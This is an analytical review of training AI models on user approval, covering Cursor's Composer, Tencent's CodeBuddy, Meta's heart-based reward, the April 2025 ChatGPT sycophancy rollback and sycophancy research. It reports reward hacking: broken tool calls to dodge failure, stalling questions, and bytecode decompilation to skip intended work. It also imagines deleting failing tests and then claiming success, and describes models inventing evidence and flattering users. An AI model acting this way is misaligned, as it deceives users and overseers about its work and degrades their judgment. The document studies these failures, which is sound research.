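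The result is plausible, but its cause is hard to determine. Users may complain less because the answers arrive sooner. A model that attempts less can also be faster, and users may be more likely to keep small edits than ambitious ones. The test also measures much the same things as the reward probably does, so it is good evidence that live training changed those measurements but weaker evidence that it improved the code.

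### Two reward hacks and their repairs

Composer needs tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes it writes a tool call that the system can't execute. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

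Suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. If the chance of success is p, a proper attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is −0.6 when p is 20%. Discarding a broken call has the same effect on training as giving it a reward of 0, so a broken call scores better than a proper attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, a proper attempt is always at least as good.

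The model never trained on the discarded examples, so they could not have directly made broken calls more likely. But each penalised failure shifted probability from proper attempts at similar tasks to other responses, including ones that were never penalised. Training can therefore produce this pattern without the model planning anything.

The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a question contains no code to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking about them. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so banning questions entirely would have been a bad fix. However, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the rate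 stabilised.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but one possible fix would be a small penalty for each question. If a good edit scored 1, a bad one −1 and a question −0.4, asking would score better on average than editing only when the chance of a good edit was below 30%. This threshold resembles Tab's 25% rule, but the developers chose Tab's threshold, whereas with Composer they discovered that doing nothing earned a better reward than they had intended.

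### Would users catch a hack?

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training, but expect users' objections to expose it. Their examples give limited support for this. When a tool call broke, users could see that the task had stalled, and some probably complained. But Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints couldn't affect the reward. Cursor found the problem with the questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, which a developer can also do in simulation.

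Users are most likely to expose a hack that gets in their way, such as stalling or asking repeated questions about a one-line change. Even these hacks may take a while to expose, because the first question can seem careful and a programmer may blame a failed command on the network.

Other hacks would please users. An assistant could suppress an error message by writing code that ignores the error, or delete a failing test and report that all tests pass. A programmer who sees a clean result would keep the edit and not complain, so both of Cursor's published measures of user reaction would improve. Jackson and colleagues mention another such hack, in which a model splits code into needlessly small functions to improve its complexity score. Many programmers would keep that code too, since it works.

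A metric can also favour behaviour too trivial for anyone to object to. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of 10-character suggestions and 30% of 100-character ones. The short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but they supply only 6 accepted characters per suggestion, compared with 30 for the long ones. GitHub added a measure of how many accepted characters stay in the code, which rose by 20% with its new model. However, that measure also counts padding that nobody bothers to delete.

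The other half of Jackson and colleagues' argument, that nothing beyond the benchmark exposes a cheat in simulation, is too strong. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, the model decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found and diagnosed the problem with the help of automated monitoring tools, without involving any users. Live reactions are a useful extra warning, but developers still need to look for the hacks that make users happy.

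### Why Cursor still relies on simulation

Cursor, which publicises its live training, has also kept expanding its simulated training. It trained Composer 2 in two phases, first on more text and code, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. One computing cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once and start more than 500 a second. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The extra text and code also contributed to this gain, and a benchmark score can't be compared directly with the share of edits that users keep. Still, the changes Cursor reports from Composer's live training are much smaller. Cursor's larger gain from live training, the 28% higher acceptance rate, came with Tab, which has the much narrower job of suggesting the next edit.

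Cursor says it trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It needed harder tasks because the model had begun to get most of the existing ones right. The figure counts tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the total computing went into simulation. But if live data were close to replacing synthetic tasks, Cursor would have had little reason to make so many more of them.

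In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Cassano called live training "pretty inefficient" at present. Processors stand idle while the system waits for reactions to the latest version, and each update has to be large. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that runs Composer during training, added that a simulation can give the model 16 or 128 attempts at the same request, whereas a live user sees one. Strange attempts also do more harm in the product, where they spoil somebody's work instead of just wasting some computing time.

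Cassano said a more basic obstacle is that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation and releases it only when it is good enough to attract users, whose feedback can then improve it. Dzhulgakov called live training a "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day be a big one.

Simulation can also give more precise corrections than most users do. A session may contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model towards the response it would have given with the hint. Wang and colleagues use a similar method but take their hints from users' replies. A user who gets a working result has no reason to mention one failed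 call, but Cursor can supply a hint whenever it detects the error.

Real use still shapes the simulation. Requests in CursorBench have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined, and they require far larger changes to the code. Cursor updates the benchmark as people's habits change. Real data used this way helps the developer choose training tasks and tests, without using anyone's approval as the reward.

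Cursor's later plans are less clear. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor and presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes Grok 4.5 as the first model the two companies built together. Neither account mentions live training.

### Training on the code that users finally write

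Tencent's approach does not involve asking users whether they approved. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model for CodeBuddy, a coding product with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. The system is deployed, but the developers train the model to imitate a dataset they build from logged sessions.

When CodeBuddy offers a completion, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text that fills the gap, whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the text in the gap becomes the training target. A language model shortens it to the piece that would have been useful at that moment, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. For every ten other examples, the dataset includes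 one where the right choice was to suggest nothing.

The acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, it was 25.0% with a conventionally trained model and 37.6% with the new one. Dong and colleagues used A/B tests to choose the mixture of training data, but they don't describe a randomised comparison for these figures. The users, their projects and the rest of the product could also have changed over the five months.

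The share of all code that the model wrote increased much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative rise of 9% compared with 39% for acceptance. This may be because the model learned to make fewer or shorter suggestions that people were more likely to accept, the effect GitHub worried about. That could still be an improvement, as it was with Tab, but it would not mean the model had become 39% more useful.

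Final code is a better target than a thumbs-up in that the model can't flatter a programmer into writing different code as easily as into clicking a button. But when someone accepts a faulty suggestion without reading it, the fault becomes part of the target and the next model learns to repeat it. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix before a deadline.

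CodeBuddy receives about 273 completion requests per user each day, or at least 2.7 million in total. The main dataset had only 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests, and much of the work was choosing which examples to keep.

### Hearts as a reward

People who chat with an AI for company or advice don't have the check that a coding assistant's users get from using its code, so a reward based on their reactions depends more on how an answer feels. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users gave its messages. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because the natural rate of about 0.1% would have given the model very few to learn from.

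Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts, the reward model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A developer could therefore use the reward model to estimate users' reactions before releasing a new version. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

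Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each used a reward for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on the judgments of paid raters. The versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (95% interval) | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
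|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that the aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness score, but only differences between such scores are meaningful, not percentages. If the helpfulness model follows the standard formula for choices between two answers, the gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but safety violations also rose slightly on prompts designed to provoke them.

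The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The model also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing nonsense. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

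For every 100,000 messages, the aggressive version received about 28 more hearts and used the word "bye" in about 2,080 more messages. A reward based on very few reactions therefore changes the messages that all users see. But the extra goodbyes probably caused little of the increase in hearts. Even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%.

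Shorter conversations could explain more, because the test measures hearts per message. Suppose 1% of conversations end with a heart and each contains ten messages from the chatbot, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends them after eight messages, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase with no extra hearts. Han and colleagues checked that individual replies stayed about the same length, but that doesn't rule out shorter conversations.

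The statistical evidence for the moderate version is also weaker than it looks. Meta randomised users, but the significance test treats every prompt as independent. The p-value is 0.034, and the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level if correlation between the same user's reactions increased the variance by about 17%. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough. The aggressive version's gain in hearts per message is much more secure, because the variance would have to be about nine times as large for it to lose significance.

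Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But satisfied people may both give hearts and stay, without one causing the other. Even if the link were causal, the aggressive version raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points, which would improve the odds by about 0.02%.

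They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two rewards together. If the rewards are added, a poor answer can still earn a high total if it is charming enough. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, but only for faults that the helpfulness model can detect.

Rewarding social chatbots for engagement is an older idea. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, reported in 2023 that it had trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The method achieved Chai's goal of holding people's attention, whereas hearts pushed Meta's chatbot towards ending conversations, but neither result shows whether people were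 better off.

### What A/B tests miss over longer periods

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. If the groups are large enough and differ only in which version they get, the difference in their behaviour comes from the version. Neither simulated users nor old records can establish that a version caused a difference in real people's behaviour. But the result holds only for what the company measured, during the period it measured.

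A badly chosen measure can undo the benefit of random assignment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of a training loop like Cursor's. A programmer's decision to accept or reject a suggestion supplies the reward, and the developer releases the new model if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. Because the reward and the test use the same signal, the test can't show whether that signal is a good reward, and a model that has learned to win acceptance with trivial or misleading suggestions will pass.

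Short tests can also mislead, because first impressions may not last. People may enjoy a warmer tone for a week and then find it tiresome, or come to rely on a chatbot in a way they later regret. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update. The published results from Cursor and Meta include no long-term follow-up of users who received different versions.

Frequent updates create a further problem, because each one can do too little harm to detect. A company that releases a version every five hours could release about 144 in a month. If half of an assistant's edits initially come with a proper test, and each version lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points, the company would need about 4 million cases per version to detect the change from one version to the next. After a month, the share would have fallen by about 14 points, and 200 cases per version would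 be enough to detect the drop.

To catch slow changes that a comparison of neighbouring versions misses, a company could keep a random group of users on an old version for months and compare them with everyone else. It would have to measure something outside the reward, such as faults that reviewers later find in the code. However, the users on the old version would go without real improvements, and their model would become outdated as programming tools change. The groups can also affect each other, because programmers on the same team may use different versions to edit the same code. Assigning whole teams to one version would reduce that problem but leave fewer independent groups to compare, so the test would need more customers or more time.

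## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and what people approve

Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it ran a small A/B test, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because it flattered people. OpenAI then published two accounts of what happened, which make this an unusually well-documented case of users approving of a worse model.

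### How the update went out

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and newer data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

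The combined model did well in automatic tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. It also did well in the A/B test, where OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and decided to release the model.

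OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see the problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A leaked copy published by The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that they removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe". On Monday 28 April they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

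Four OpenAI employees later said that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The Decoder's summary of the same investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company. The investigation also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going, and three employees say the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

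### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI observed that the new version was more sycophantic but was less certain why. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more of the blame on feedback and said the company had focused too much on short-term reactions.

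Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a plain answer 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer a 0.12-point advantage. With one change, the plain answer still leads by 0.18, and with two by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. Removing any one change would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to call one of them the cause. To measure what the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have had to train a version with every combination of the changes, or eight versions for three changes. Neither account reports such a comparison.

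Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then optimised too hard against it. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's account. Lambert also quotes the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Such a user often has pride at stake, unlike a paid rater judging an answer to a stranger's question.

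OpenAI released major updates only every few months, so this one was not strictly live training. It is evidence about using approval as a reward, not about a fast training loop. A faster loop would have helped only if users had rated the flattering version lower, and in the A/B test they seemed to like it.

### The same users exposed the fault

Like Cursor's, the A/B test was weak because it measured much the same thing as part of the reward. But once the update was in wide use, people noticed within days what the tests had missed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and Lambert describes a huge backlash. Praise that seems deserved in a private conversation seems less deserved once people discover that everyone else is getting it too. A thumbs-up can't reflect that discovery, because it records one person's reaction to one answer. OpenAI's staff could also read complaints and decide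 what they meant, which an automatic reward would not have done.

So releasing the update to real users revealed the problem, even though their approval had failed as a measure of quality. But the flattery was crude, and a milder version might have stayed in the product for months. Even in four days, the update reached a great many people, some of whom were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

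### OpenAI's repairs and later measurements

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on trials and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and let users choose between several default personalities.

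Later measurements show flattery remained common in AI models, but they don't isolate the effect of these repairs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models giving advice endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, on average. In disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

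According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o. An average over 11 models doesn't show whether ChatGPT improved, but the preprint does show that the problem was older than the April update. For one experiment, the researchers picked four disputes in which a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with a person the forum had judged wrong.

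### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers suspected human ratings of encouraging flattery well before the ChatGPT update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the model

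P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's influence on the choice. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen. No feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness helped an answer too.

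If agreement raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, α is only about 0.24. Training can still turn an advantage this small into a habit of agreeing, unless another part of the reward counteracts it.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up.

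Optimizing for such rewards had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so the raters' choices can't have been its only source.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and these 2023 results did not fully separate that from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim in HH-RLHF and two other collections was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

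| Collection | Who made the choices | Both answers agreed equally | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | 39.6% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | People rating answers to their own prompts | 51.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

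Overall, people preferred agreement only modestly, and often most strongly where it was justified. That weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But the collection most like a product's thumbs ratings, in which people judged answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest gap where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This is a concern for live feedback, and the overall figure of 8.6 points hides it. The exception fits Schulman's suggestion, though the collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

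### Raters who want the truth and can't find it

People may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it's wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who earned more for judging correctly. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories, using reward models that imitated human judgments. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

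Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with access to the text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval rates by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. When the story model was trained with a general reward model, evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. The students' overall error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The story model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

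A later check of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on part of this. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to give correct answers, though it could still learn to make its answers convincing.

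Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, which they let reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again, the new model did little better than guessing, but it did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. They found that many of the programming problems had been cut off too, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people.

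The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on paid raters' choices makes models misleading. It is more informative about training on ratings from people who lack access to the facts, as many users do. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### What flattery does to the person who receives it

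A thumbs-up for flattery matters more because flattery can affect people. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

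People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The effects on judgment were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. Telling them that a human had written the reply did not detectably change those effects.

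These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemns them. The condemning version could also have been unfair, since the conflicts were ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supplies some of the missing evidence by comparing four versions of an assistant for everyday tasks: objective, default, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Participants gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. But the default version had the highest averages for satisfaction and trust, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those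 of either sycophantic version. This suggests that people mark down bluntness more clearly than they reward extra flattery. However, a company's A/B test can detect much smaller differences than an experiment like this, and the default assistant may already have been flattering.

People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' average sycophancy ratings for the high- and low-sycophancy chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a random rating of the high-sycophancy version would exceed one of the low-sycophancy version about 95% of the time. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. A product that asks users only whether an answer was good misses information that a more specific question could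 provide.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because they rank posts by predicting how people will react. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants judged both sets in random order, without knowing which was which.

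The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest ones and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. They also left people feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet participants did not prefer the political posts that it selected. A developer who rewarded only time spent would have wrongly inferred that they did.

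Milli and colleagues then ranked the collected posts by what each person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may also have favoured posts that people already agreed with, so asking people what they want does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. The study audited posts at one moment and did not change anyone's feed, so it can't show how people's opinions would have developed under either ranking.

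### When approval is right

Most approval is deserved. OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right. Many requests also have no correct answer. If someone wants a cheerful tone, or comfort after a bad day, an answer is good mostly because they like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who posted about ChatGPT valued its validation and used it for emotional support, while others complained that its praise for everything made its judgments worthless.

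On this view, a company that overrides its users' ratings is being paternalistic. It replaces their idea of a good conversation with its own, and it may have commercial or political reasons for doing so. The objection is serious when a developer decides that adults shouldn't have a warm assistant. It is much weaker when the company overrides ratings that reward the assistant for telling someone a false claim is true, because most people who ask a factual question want to know the answer.

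Letting each user choose how much encouragement to receive may not solve the problem, because tone and substance are hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite unjustified agreement. Putting a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it. That conversation should not have had this effect if the models were only adapting to the current user's preferences.

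A developer can test whether approval reflects a preference or a lapse of judgment. One way is to calculate how much approval an answer gains by agreeing,

Δ = approval when the assistant agrees − approval when it disagrees

separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. Suppose Δ is +20 points when they are right and −10 when they are wrong. Approval then tracks the truth and makes a reasonable reward. If Δ is +20 in both cases, people are rewarding agreement for its own sake. This requires independent checks of a sample of claims, and it works only for claims that someone can check.

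When people seek advice about a personal dispute, a developer could first ask whether they want support or criticism, and later tell them how the assistant would have answered the other person. Those who wanted comfort may be just as happy with the answer after learning that the assistant would have comforted their opponent too, but those who took it for an impartial verdict probably won't be. A comparison group is also necessary. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes people who make the same decision without a chatbot, which can help separate the harm done by flattery from mistakes that people would have made anyway. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) measures both people's confidence and whether they discover the right answer, so that greater confidence isn't mistaken for greater accuracy.

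OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction implies asking users for a second rating weeks later. That rating is less reliable for detecting the kind of harm that Cheng and colleagues found than for detecting a bad purchase. If a chatbot convinces someone that a quarrel was entirely the other side's fault, that person may lose a friend and still be satisfied with the advice. To detect this harm, researchers would have to find out whether the two people made up, and preferably ask the friend. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they later did.
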